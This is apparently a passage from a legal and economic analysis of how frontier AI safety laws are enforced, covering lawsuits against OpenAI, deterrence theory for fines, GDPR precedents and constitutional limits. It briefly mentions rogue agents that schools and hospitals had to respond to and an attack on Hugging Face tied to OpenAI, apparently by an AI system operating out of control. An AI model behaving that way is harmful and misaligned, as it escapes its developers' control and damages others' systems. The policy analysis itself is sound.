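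The suit seeks only an injunction. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the UCL; only public prosecutors can. California voters tightened the law in 2004 after a wave of abusive suits against small businesses. Since then, a private plaintiff, unlike Bonta, must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice it is suing over, so even a well-founded general fear of catastrophe is not enough.

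For an advocacy group, the loss can be the cost of its staff's time. In 2023, the California Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had diverted staff to help doctors respond to one of Aetna's policies. The organization must have spent the resources pursuing a genuine, existing mission, in response to a practice that threatened that mission, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. A group that had its staff help schools or hospitals respond to rogue agents would have a reasonable claim, and a stronger one than a group that only wrote press releases about them.

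The groups also have to connect their losses to what each company did. Staff time spent on OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would be an awkward basis for suing Meta. The groups might argue that all five companies engage in the same practice of developing models they can't control, but the companies will surely reply that their safety measures differ. Federal courts would probably be even less receptive, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization can't create a right to sue in federal court simply by spending money to oppose something. California courts don't have to follow that rule.

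If the groups get past this stage, they will need to propose an order that a judge is willing to issue. An order to stop developing frontier models would affect a whole industry, and California judges sometimes refuse to decide complex economic policy questions under the UCL because they think those questions belong to legislators or regulators. A narrower order, such as a ban on running hacking tests on any system with a route to the internet, would be easier to justify and supervise, but it would do far less about the catastrophic risks described in the opening pages of the complaint.

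The private suit has one advantage over the state's, because the groups could continue their case against the other four companies if Bonta settled with OpenAI on terms they considered weak.

### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI over harms to ChatGPT users five months before California did. Of the ten counts, four allege deceptive or unfair practices, two negligence, two product liability, one fraud and one public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $10,000 per violation, four times California's. Florida also seeks damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits. The Florida Attorney General alleges that children have become addicted to the chatbot and that OpenAI has used it to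 collect their data without parental oversight.

The product liability counts could matter most for other developers. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. If a Florida court decides that ChatGPT is a product rather than a service or a form of speech, the state won't have to prove negligence by OpenAI on those counts. The claim against Altman personally is also unusual. A company's leaders can treat a penalty under the frontier acts as a business expense, but they can't do that as easily with a judgment against themselves.

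Boone reports that at least eight states already had cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT when California sued. These states allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving the model. The cases concern injuries to individual users, most of which fall far below the threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act. So far, states have had more to enforce under general consumer and injury law than under the statutes written for frontier models.

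### New York and the EU

New York's attorney general has a new AI unit but can't seek a RAISE Act penalty for conduct before January 1, 2027. Registration becomes compulsory that day. The first penalty under a state frontier law could easily be the daily charge for a missing disclosure statement, because the violation is simple to prove and the charge doesn't require a lawsuit.

In the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect. By early December, no formal proceeding against a model provider and no fine had become public.

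Four months is too short to conclude much from that. The Commission prefers to begin with informal dialogues, which outsiders may not hear about, and it can't yet act on shortcomings in many older models because their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

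## Are the penalties large enough to change what developers do?

A $1 million penalty is probably enough to make a large developer file its paperwork on time, but it is far too small to stop a developer that could gain hundreds of millions of dollars by breaking its safety framework. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover could deter such a violation, but only if companies expect the Commission to impose it.

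The usual economic model for this question dates to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker gave it its modern form in 1968. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, survey the large literature that followed.

### Weighing the gain against the penalty

A company considering breaking a rule can compare its gain, g, with the expected penalty. If it has a probability p of paying a fine F, the expected penalty is pF. A company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk will break the rule if g is larger than pF, so the fine must be larger than g/p to deter it.

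Economists often base the fine on the harm instead. If a violation causes harm h and the chance of being caught is p, a fine of h/p makes the company bear that harm on average. For example, if a violation does $10 million of damage and the state catches one violator in four, a $40 million fine gives an expected penalty of $10 million. The company will then break the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses. Such violations may be acceptable for ordinary pollution, but few people would accept them when the harm is a catastrophe, so asking whether the penalty exceeds the company's gain is usually more useful for AI safety rules.

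Becker pointed out that a state can get the same deterrence more cheaply by raising the fine and investigating less. A 50% chance of a $10 million fine and a 5% chance of a $100 million fine both cost a company $5 million on average, but the second requires far fewer investigators. This is attractive for AI safety because few public servants can judge whether a company tested a model properly. But Polinsky and Shavell also give reasons to stop short of the highest possible fine. Many people dislike risk, and a huge fine for a minor offence seems unfair. Companies also respond to the probability they perceive, so a large fine that no regulator has ever imposed may not worry them much.

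Court mistakes weaken deterrence because a company that breaks the rule might be cleared, and one that obeys it might be penalized anyway. In the model, a company breaks the rule if its gain from doing so, g, is larger than (1 − a − c)pF, where F is the fine, p is the chance of facing a case, a is the chance that the court clears a guilty company, and c is the chance that it penalizes an innocent one. If a is 20% and c is 10%, the fine has to be about 43% larger to deter as well as it would if courts made no mistakes. Mistakes are more likely while no court has decided what it means to follow a safety framework. Settlements reduce deterrence further, since a company normally settles only if that costs it less than it expects to lose at trial.

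### When the harm is larger than the company

The formula h/p stops working when the fine it requires is more than the company could pay. Suppose a model contributes to a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, and the state has a one in two chance of winning its case. The fine would have to be $2 trillion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, values Anthropic, the biggest AI company, at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. So no AI company could pay such a fine.

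Shareholders can lose only what they invested. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, they lose the same amount whether the damage is $2 trillion or $20 trillion, so a larger fine has no additional deterrent effect.

A law can avoid much of this problem by penalizing the dangerous act instead of the disaster. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can fine the company without waiting for a spill, and the fine can be much smaller than a fine for a spill because most substandard tanks never leak. If skipping a safety test adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million. If p is one half, the right fine is $200 million, which a large developer could pay.

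SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act all penalize dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt, so their basic design is sound, but the size of the penalties is a weakness. With the same disaster and the same p, a $1 million fine covers the expected harm only if skipping the test adds a risk of no more than 1 in 2 million. Nobody can estimate such risks that precisely, which is a drawback of penalizing conduct, but assuming that they are always so small would be optimistic.

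When no fine a company could pay is large enough to deter it, a government needs other sanctions. It can prevent the harm directly, for example by taking a model off the market, which works even if the company doesn't fear a fine. It can also threaten individuals with penalties. Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison may be justified for employees who could cause more harm than they could pay for, because their employer can punish them only financially. None of the three state acts penalizes individual managers, who may earn bonuses and promotions from a fast release while the company pays the fine.

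### Ten and a half minutes of revenue

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualized revenue of $50 billion, according to Landymore. At that rate, it earns $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. The table compares OpenAI with a developer that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold in the state acts.

| | OpenAI, at $50 billion a year | Developer with $500 million a year |
|---|---|---|
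| $1 million as a share of annual revenue | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Time needed to earn $1 million | 10.5 minutes | 17.5 hours |
| 3% of annual revenue | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| A tenth of one month's revenue | $417 million | $4.2 million |
| Fine needed to outweigh that gain if p is one half | $833 million | $8.3 million |
| Fine needed if p is one tenth | $4.2 billion | $42 million |

The last three rows concern a hypothetical violation. Suppose OpenAI skips a test that its framework requires to release a model a month early, ahead of a competitor. The early release keeps customers who bring in a tenth of that month's revenue, about $417 million. If OpenAI has a 50% chance of having to pay a fine, the fine must exceed about $833 million to make the violation unprofitable. A $1 million penalty would be too small even if OpenAI were certain to pay it, because the early release would bring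 in that much in an hour and 45 minutes.

A $1 million penalty is still too small to deter the smaller developer, but it is much closer to the amount needed. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53 would have deterred this developer, but not OpenAI.

A fine of 3% of revenue would deter both companies if they think the probability of having to pay it (p) is above about 28%. If they put p at only 10%, the fine is too small to deter either. The longer the advantage from an early release lasts, the higher p has to be. If the release protects a tenth of revenue for three months, p has to be above 83%.

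These figures probably overstate the immediate gain, because they count revenue rather than profit. Running a model for customers is expensive, and Landymore reports that OpenAI had operating losses of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. If OpenAI kept only 40% of the extra revenue after costs, the necessary fine would fall to about $333 million. But customers who switch to a competitor may stay away for years, so an early release could be worth much more than one month's sales. The EU calculates its 3% from the previous year's actual turnover, which would probably give less than $1.5 billion, because the annualized figure includes a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products.

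Complying with most duties in the state acts costs a developer much less than delaying a release. A transparency report takes some staff time to write, and outsiders can see when one is missing, so a violation is likely to be detected. A $1 million penalty is therefore a good reason to publish the report. The penalty is weakest against a company that skips a test or hides an incident, because the gain can be very large and the violation is hard to detect.

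### What happened when regulators fined paper mills

Small fines can greatly change behavior in some industries. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills, which had to report their discharges of two kinds of water pollution every month. From 1988 to 1996 the mills committed 423 violations, but regulators issued only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

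The study estimates how likely a mill was to exceed its limit in a given month, depending on whether the regulator had fined any mill in the same state during the previous year. It controls for differences between mills and states, changes in production, and the fact that regulators inspect the worst offenders more often. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, and the other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year, the reduction was about 27%.

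The size of the fine mattered much less. A fine that was 1% larger led to 0.11% fewer violations, so doubling the fine would cut violations by about 7% if the same relationship held for larger changes. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward's later paper, *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that many mills already below their legal limits reduced their pollution further when a regulator fined somebody else.

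Frontier developers would probably react to each other's fines too, because there are only a few of them and their lawyers follow the same cases. The first penalty under a frontier act could change every developer's estimate of p. But if the maximum penalty is $1 million, even raising p from zero to one adds at most $1 million to the expected penalty for a violation. An increase of that size could improve incident reporting without persuading anyone to delay an important release.

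The finding that larger fines had little effect is less likely to apply to AI developers. Regulators fined the mills between $500 and $600,000, which gives little indication of how a company would respond to a fine of $1.5 billion. The mills' violations also depended mostly on routine choices about maintenance, production and staff attention. A mill probably gained little from each violation compared with what a developer could gain by releasing a major AI model early.

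The mills were also easier to supervise. A regulator could compare a monthly figure with a legal limit, and a mill employee who falsified the figure could go to jail. An AI developer has to judge for itself whether an event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, and the state acts have no criminal penalties. If the number of reports fell after a fine, the state would struggle to tell whether developers were having fewer incidents or hiding more of them.

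Other research doesn't settle whether the certainty or the size of a penalty matters more. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, cites earlier work in which a higher probability of punishment had more effect than a heavier punishment, but also experiments that found the opposite.

### Fines under the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It is a closer precedent for the AI Act because it also sets maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, up to 4%. In the UK, then still an EU member, the maximum fine rose from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever was higher. Britain had already made penalties easier to impose in 2015, when it stopped requiring the regulator to prove substantial damage or distress in some privacy cases. California made a similar change between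 SB 1047 and SB 53.

Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, tested whether British companies responded by looking for more cybersecurity staff. They used more than 5,000 of the regulator's actions to identify the industries most exposed to it, then compared job advertisements in those industries with those in less exposed industries in the same local area. After the 2015 reform, the share of advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% in the exposed industries relative to the others. The increase reached 52% after the maximum fine went up. The change came from companies that handled a lot of data.

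This is better evidence than the paper mill data for capping fines at a share of turnover instead of a fixed amount. But the GDPR changed companies' duties as well as their potential fines, so the effect can't all be attributed to the higher maximum. Hiring security staff doesn't guarantee fewer data breaches, either. A large AI developer facing a higher maximum would very likely hire more compliance staff too, but it might still overrule them when a competitor was about to release a better model.

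The GDPR had a smaller effect on online tracking, which was central to many companies' income. *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (Miller, 2025) summarizes a 32-month comparison of 294 EU and non-EU websites. Tracking increased in both groups, but the average EU site had about four fewer trackers (15%) than it would have had without the law. In a broader sample of nearly 30,000 websites, the reduction was only about one tracker per site.

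Miller also observed that tracking fell after Google received a €50 million fine in 2019, then rebounded. Similarly, *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022) describes a drop in tracking on EU news and media sites that reversed several months after the GDPR took effect. If AI developers behave the same way, regulators will have to keep enforcing the law after an early fine.

The effect of a single fine is hard to isolate. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined website use after the same Google fine, which France's regulator imposed, and found a change across the EU but none specific to France. The publicity may have made companies across Europe take the law more seriously, or an existing trend may have continued.

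More recent figures show a larger difference between countries. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) compared visits to 525 globally popular websites from ten countries and found 50.5% fewer connections to trackers from the EU than from elsewhere. By March 2026, EU regulators had issued 833 fines, totaling about €3 billion, for using data without a sufficient legal basis. The paper calls strong enforcement essential. But EU law also requires websites to get permission before tracking, while users in California and Australia have to opt out, so the fines explain at most part of the difference.

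France has made large privacy fines more common. Its privacy regulator imposed €486.8 million in fines in 2025, almost nine times as much as in 2024, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. One of the regulator's commissioners said that severe sanctions had influenced companies' behavior. But regulators tend to think their sanctions work, and the largest fine of 2025 gives some reason for doubt. The regulator fined Google a record €325 million over its handling of cookies, six years after Google had received a €50 million fine.

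Zhou (2025) attributes part of the GDPR's weak deterrence to inconsistent and inefficient enforcement by the national authorities it depended on, and expects similar trouble under the AI Act. This is a serious concern for AI systems that national authorities supervise, but less so for general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises all the providers itself. There are also few enough providers for the AI Office to examine each one closely, which no privacy regulator could do with millions of websites. Therefore, p could be much higher than it was under the GDPR.

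### Reputation, customers and investors

A developer may worry more about a fall in its share price than about the fine itself. Share prices fell by about 1% on average in the three days after 25 announcements of GDPR fines, and the loss in market value usually far exceeded the fine. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall is $15 billion, or 15,000 times the $1 million maximum fine under SB 53. This comparison is rough because 25 announcements are a small sample and investors might ignore a fine that size for a late report. But they would probably react strongly to proof that a company had lied about losing control of a model.

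*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) argues that a €1 million fine is no threat to a company with billions in profit, but that some companies may fear public criticism more than a fine. An AI developer has to keep the trust of banks, hospitals and governments that put sensitive information into its models. It may also need new investors. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A court ruling that a company had misled the public about safety could do serious damage at such a moment, even if the penalty was small.

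Lawsuits also expose a company's internal messages through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and some of those messages can help other people sue. A developer that would readily pay a $1 million penalty might still work hard to keep its safety team's emails out of court.

Because of these pressures, SB 53 shouldn't be judged by its maximum penalty alone. But the pressures depend on people finding out about a violation, and they can also give a company more reason to hide it. If disclosing an incident would reduce a company's value by $15 billion, a $1 million penalty for failing to report it gives the company very little reason to do so. Reputational pressure therefore works best against violations that outsiders can see, such as a missing framework, where the legal penalty was already fairly effective.

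### Can a penalty be too large?

The case against much heavier penalties is that they could defeat what Ziosi describes as SB 53's purpose, to generate evidence. Most of that evidence has to come from developers. If an inaccurate sentence could cost a company $1 billion, its lawyers would limit its safety reports to what the law required. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements would help, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't want to rely on it with that much money at stake.

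Polinsky and Shavell describe how a state could reduce this problem by charging companies that report their own violations slightly less than they would expect to pay for hiding them. Suppose the state has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden violation that carries a $500 million fine. Hiding it costs the company $100 million on average. If the company owed only $90 million for reporting itself, it would have a reason to come forward, and the penalty would deter violations almost as well. If the maximum fine were $1 million, hiding the violation would cost only $200,000 on average, so reporting it could not save the company more than that, which is too little to influence a large developer.

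A higher maximum penalty lets a state offer companies a larger discount in return for honesty. None of the three state acts guarantees such a discount, and raising the maximum without one could make companies more secretive.

Heavy fines can also burden smaller companies. Koutroumpis and colleagues found that stronger data protection enforcement in the UK reduced company entry rates in the most exposed industries by up to 12% and increased exit rates by up to 13%. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* likewise describes harm to start-ups, innovation and competition. This evidence is more relevant to the AI Act, which can fine small model providers heavily, than to the American acts, which spare smaller developers.

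Large companies can be over-deterred too. If they can't tell exactly what the law requires, they may take expensive precautions that add little safety, or hold back products that would help people. A hospital that gets a useful model six months late is worse off, even though nobody will count the delay as a harm of regulation. This risk is a strong reason to define duties clearly and fine only careless or deliberate violations, but a weaker reason to set a low maximum fine, because a judge can still impose a small fine for a small mistake.

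A low maximum also makes it harder to penalize serious violations more than minor ones. The law should give a company that has already missed a deadline a reason to report late instead of never. Under SB 53, the difference between a token penalty and the maximum equals only about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

### Five ways to set the amount

Legislators can set a penalty as a fixed sum or base it on the company's revenue, the cost of training the model, the length of the violation or the profit from it. The amounts below are for a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue that gains $417 million from a violation.

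| Basis | Maximum in the example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum, as in SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Simple and predictable | Loses force as companies grow |
| Share of revenue, as in the AI Act | $1.5 billion at 3% | Grows with the company | Includes revenue that has nothing to do with AI |
| Share of computing costs, as in SB 1047 | $100 million for a first violation, if computing cost $1 billion | Works for companies with few sales | Falls as training becomes cheaper |
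| Daily charge, as in the AI Act's rules for some AI systems | $6.8 million a day at 5% of daily turnover | Grows until the company complies | Cannot undo a finished violation |
| Surrender of profits | $417 million | Targets the gain directly | Profits are hard to calculate |

A fixed maximum penalty can quickly become outdated in this industry. Landymore reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a $1 million penalty shrank by a third relative to the company's revenue.

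Setting penalties as a share of revenue solves that problem, but revenue is only a rough guide to what a company gains from a violation. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it could owe far more than a specialized AI company for the same conduct. A research company with a very capable model but no products could owe almost nothing, unless the law also sets a fixed alternative, as the EU does.

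The cost of training is a better measure for a company that hasn't started selling its model, and it excludes unrelated businesses. But at SB 1047's rate of 10% for a first violation, the computing would have to cost $8.3 billion for the penalty to reach the $833 million needed in the earlier example. More efficient training would also lower the penalty without making the model less dangerous. Training costs also don't reflect what a company earns from a model after release.

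Daily charges are most useful when a company refuses to do something it could do immediately, such as answer a regulator's questions. They are less effective when the violation itself is very profitable. If a banned feature protects a tenth of the company's revenue, that is $13.7 million a day, about twice the EU's maximum daily charge. The company would make more money by keeping the feature and paying the charge, unless the regulator also imposed a fine. The $1,000 daily charge in New York and Illinois is less than OpenAI earns in a second.

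In its pending lawsuit against OpenAI, California is asking the company to surrender profits. This remedy takes away no more than the company gained, so it deters fully only if violators are certain to pay. If the chance of having to pay is one half, a company that breaks the law to gain $417 million still comes out about $208 million ahead on average. To remove that advantage, the court would have to add a fine at least as large as the profits.

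## What legal limits could block or shrink these sanctions?

Fines large enough to deter a rich developer also give it a reason to challenge the law in court. In the United States, the developer can argue that federal law overrides the state law, that the state law violates its freedom of speech, or that a penalty is unconstitutionally large. In Europe, it can argue that a fine is disproportionate or punishes it twice for the same conduct. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on any of these arguments in a case about a frontier AI law, so the best guidance comes from cases about other laws.

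### Can Washington override the state laws?

Congress can expressly override, or preempt, state law by statute. A federal statute also preempts a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. Preemption is a weak argument against SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act for now, because Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for them to conflict with.

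President Trump signed an executive order against burdensome state AI laws on December 11, 2025. An executive order only instructs federal officials, so it can't repeal or suspend a state statute. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains that doing so takes a federal statute, a treaty, or a regulation that Congress has authorized. The order instead told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and set conditions that could cost those states some federal broadband money. The Justice Department announced the task force on January 9, 2026, and the law firm Alston & Bird expected it to challenge the RAISE Act and SB 53.

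The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over any of the three frontier acts, but it has backed Elon Musk's xAI against two other state AI laws. In April 2026 it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. It argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by considering race, sex and religion, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument wouldn't help it against the frontier acts, because they don't regulate discrimination. Colorado replaced its law in May. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

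Congress could weaken the state laws much more. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would probably cover SB 53. A three-year halt could also end cases permanently if California's default one-year limit for penalty suits kept running during it. The UCL doesn't target AI, so a suit like the pending one against OpenAI would have a better chance of surviving.

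In June, the White House and Congress were also discussing limits on state AI laws in exchange for child safety legislation. They had not agreed on a text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that the three main frontier AI proposals in Congress in early December, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would all leave stronger state laws in place.

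### When can a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. This is probably the most serious threat to the frontier acts, because so many of their duties are duties to publish. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe the three tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test if the speech isn't commercial. The state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. Few laws survive.
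- **Intermediate scrutiny** is for commercial speech, such as advertising. The state's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is for commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". The state needs only a reasonable connection to a substantial interest and must not impose an undue burden. Most laws survive.

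Two California cases show how much depends on which test a court applies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Musk's social media company challenged a content moderation law before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The law required platforms to report how their terms of service dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. The judges considered these reports noncommercial speech on politically charged subjects, so they applied strict scrutiny and blocked that part of the law. But they suggested that a state could require a company to publish its existing moderation policies.

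xAI made a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models on the market. He still chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer* review, since the Supreme Court has rarely used the latter outside misleading advertising. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he also wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

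xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit had published no decision by November 28, ten days after the company presented its case, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other AI transparency laws. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free speech organization, supports greater transparency about how companies build AI systems.

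### What a climate ruling means for SB 53

In its latest ruling on compelled disclosure, issued November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered two California climate laws. It let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

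The judges reached the opposite result for reports on emissions from suppliers and customers and reports on the financial risks of climate change, both of which they considered noncommercial speech. They thought the risk reports would make companies predict uncertain events and express value judgments on a contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges partly dissented.

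SB 53 contains duties of both kinds. The ratings in this table are estimates based on these rulings.

| Duty in SB 53 | Closest precedent | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident to the state | A company's own emissions | High |
| Publish the tests a developer ran and their results | A company's own emissions, training data summaries | Fairly high |
| Publish existing safety procedures | Existing moderation policies in *X Corp.* | Fairly high |
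| Assess and describe catastrophic risk | Climate risk reports | Uncertain |

A developer would argue that SB 53 makes it discuss a speculative and politically disputed idea, catastrophic risk from AI, on the state's terms. California has a good reply, because a developer may conclude that the risk is negligible, chooses its own danger thresholds, and is describing its own product, which customers compare with competing ones. Alston & Bird compares SB 53 to reporting rules for workplace safety, clinical trials and chemical plants, although it notes that SB 53 also covers risk assessments that companies traditionally keep internal.

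If a court applied strict scrutiny, California's choice of a light law could count against it. The judges in the climate case thought the state could have cut emissions by regulating them directly instead of making companies talk about them. By the same logic, a developer could argue that California should regulate dangerous models directly, which Newsom refused to do when he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53's ban on false statements is safer from a First Amendment challenge than its duty to publish risk assessments. The amendment doesn't protect false or misleading advertising, so a state can penalize a lie in a sales brochure, but a chief executive's essay on the future of AI is harder to classify as commercial speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because the government didn't have to show that the lie did any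 harm. SB 53's ban is narrower because it covers only material statements and exempts reasonable ones made in good faith. Even if a court blocked the duty to publish risk assessments, the state could probably still penalize a developer that chose to publish a false one.

Injunctions raise a separate free speech problem. In its Colorado case, xAI argued that the state was interfering with its models' design and output to impose an official ideology, according to TechSpot. A developer could argue that an order not to publish a model's weights is censorship in advance, which courts rarely allow. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The comparison with source code is imperfect because weights are numbers that no human can read, and a judge might also see the order as regulating what the model does rather than speech.

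### How large can an American penalty be?

The Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines. Under *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offense. Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled that this would be excessive because the money was lawful and his only offense was a failure to report.

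A developer that hid an incident in which nobody was hurt would cite this case. But reporting the incident might have helped the state prevent a disaster, and California courts also consider whether the defendant can afford the penalty. A $1 million penalty against a company with billions in revenue is almost certainly constitutional, and legislators could probably raise the maximum well above its current level without making it unconstitutional for such a company.

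The limit matters more for general laws, under which thousands of small violations can add up. In the pelvic mesh case, the California Court of Appeal rejected Johnson & Johnson's argument that a $302 million penalty was excessive, partly because of the company's wealth. Colorado's Supreme Court went further in 2019, when a motel owed $841,200 in daily fines for lacking workers' compensation insurance. It held that judges should test each day's fine for proportionality, not the total, so a very large total can be constitutional if each fine in it is proportionate.

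In August 2025, a New York appeals court threw out an order for Donald Trump and his businesses to surrender nearly half a billion dollars for overstating the value of their assets. The court considered the sum an excessive fine, and the attorney general appealed. OpenAI could make the same excessive-fine argument against California's demand for its profits, particularly if the state claims income from products that had little to do with the unsafe tests.

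### Can a company's own plan be too vague to enforce?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it prohibits. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, but companies sometimes win. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against two television networks, including a fine of about $1.24 million over a brief nude scene, because the regulator had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts.

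xAI claims that AB 2013 is vague because it doesn't specify which datasets it covers or how much detail a summary needs, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that the law gives sufficient guidance. A developer could make a similar complaint about SB 53's undefined terms, such as "materially".

A company would have more trouble arguing that its own framework is too vague. SB 53 clearly requires the company to follow its framework, and any uncertainty about what that involves comes from the company's own drafting. The hotel group Wyndham made a comparable argument after hackers stole its customers' data, claiming that the Federal Trade Commission had never specified what counted as adequate security. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015 because Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that the law might apply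 to its conduct.

Even without a constitutional argument, a developer can avoid a penalty if its promise was vague, because the attorney general may be unable to prove that the company broke it. If the promise has two plausible meanings, a judge might find a violation but set a low penalty.

Injunctions need to be more precise than penalty laws, because a company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. In 2018 a federal appeals court canceled an order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain "reasonable" data security, because neither the company nor a judge could tell what would satisfy it. An order for a developer to test its models "safely" would be too vague for the same reason. California would do better to ask for specific measures, such as cutting off internet access during hacking tests.

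### Conduct in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that trade too heavily. Developers can't easily run one version of a safety program for New York and another for Texas. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the objection that New York would therefore, in effect, dictate how a company manages its model everywhere.

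The Supreme Court made this objection much harder to win on in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the pork eaten there came from other states. The Court upheld the law and held that a state law is not invalid just because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. Developers could still argue that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefit, but that would be difficult to show because the three frontier acts are so similar and the burden is mostly paperwork.

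The rules on punishment are stricter. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court overturned $2 million in punitive damages over a car that BMW had repainted without telling the buyer. One reason was that Alabama could not punish the company for sales in other states where its conduct was lawful. An attorney general should therefore count violations with a real connection to the state, such as false statements to its residents.

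California can easily show a connection to developers headquartered there. Unlike New York's act, SB 53 isn't expressly limited to models with a link to the state, so a company that trained a model abroad could argue that California courts should not apply the act to conduct outside the state. A California court would also need jurisdiction over the company, which requires some relevant contact with California.

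### Limits on EU fines

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits penalties that are disproportionate to the offense. Judges compare the fine with the gravity and duration of the infringement. Proportionality doesn't guarantee a large reduction. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled part of the Commission's decision against Google over its Android phone software, but reduced the fine only from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

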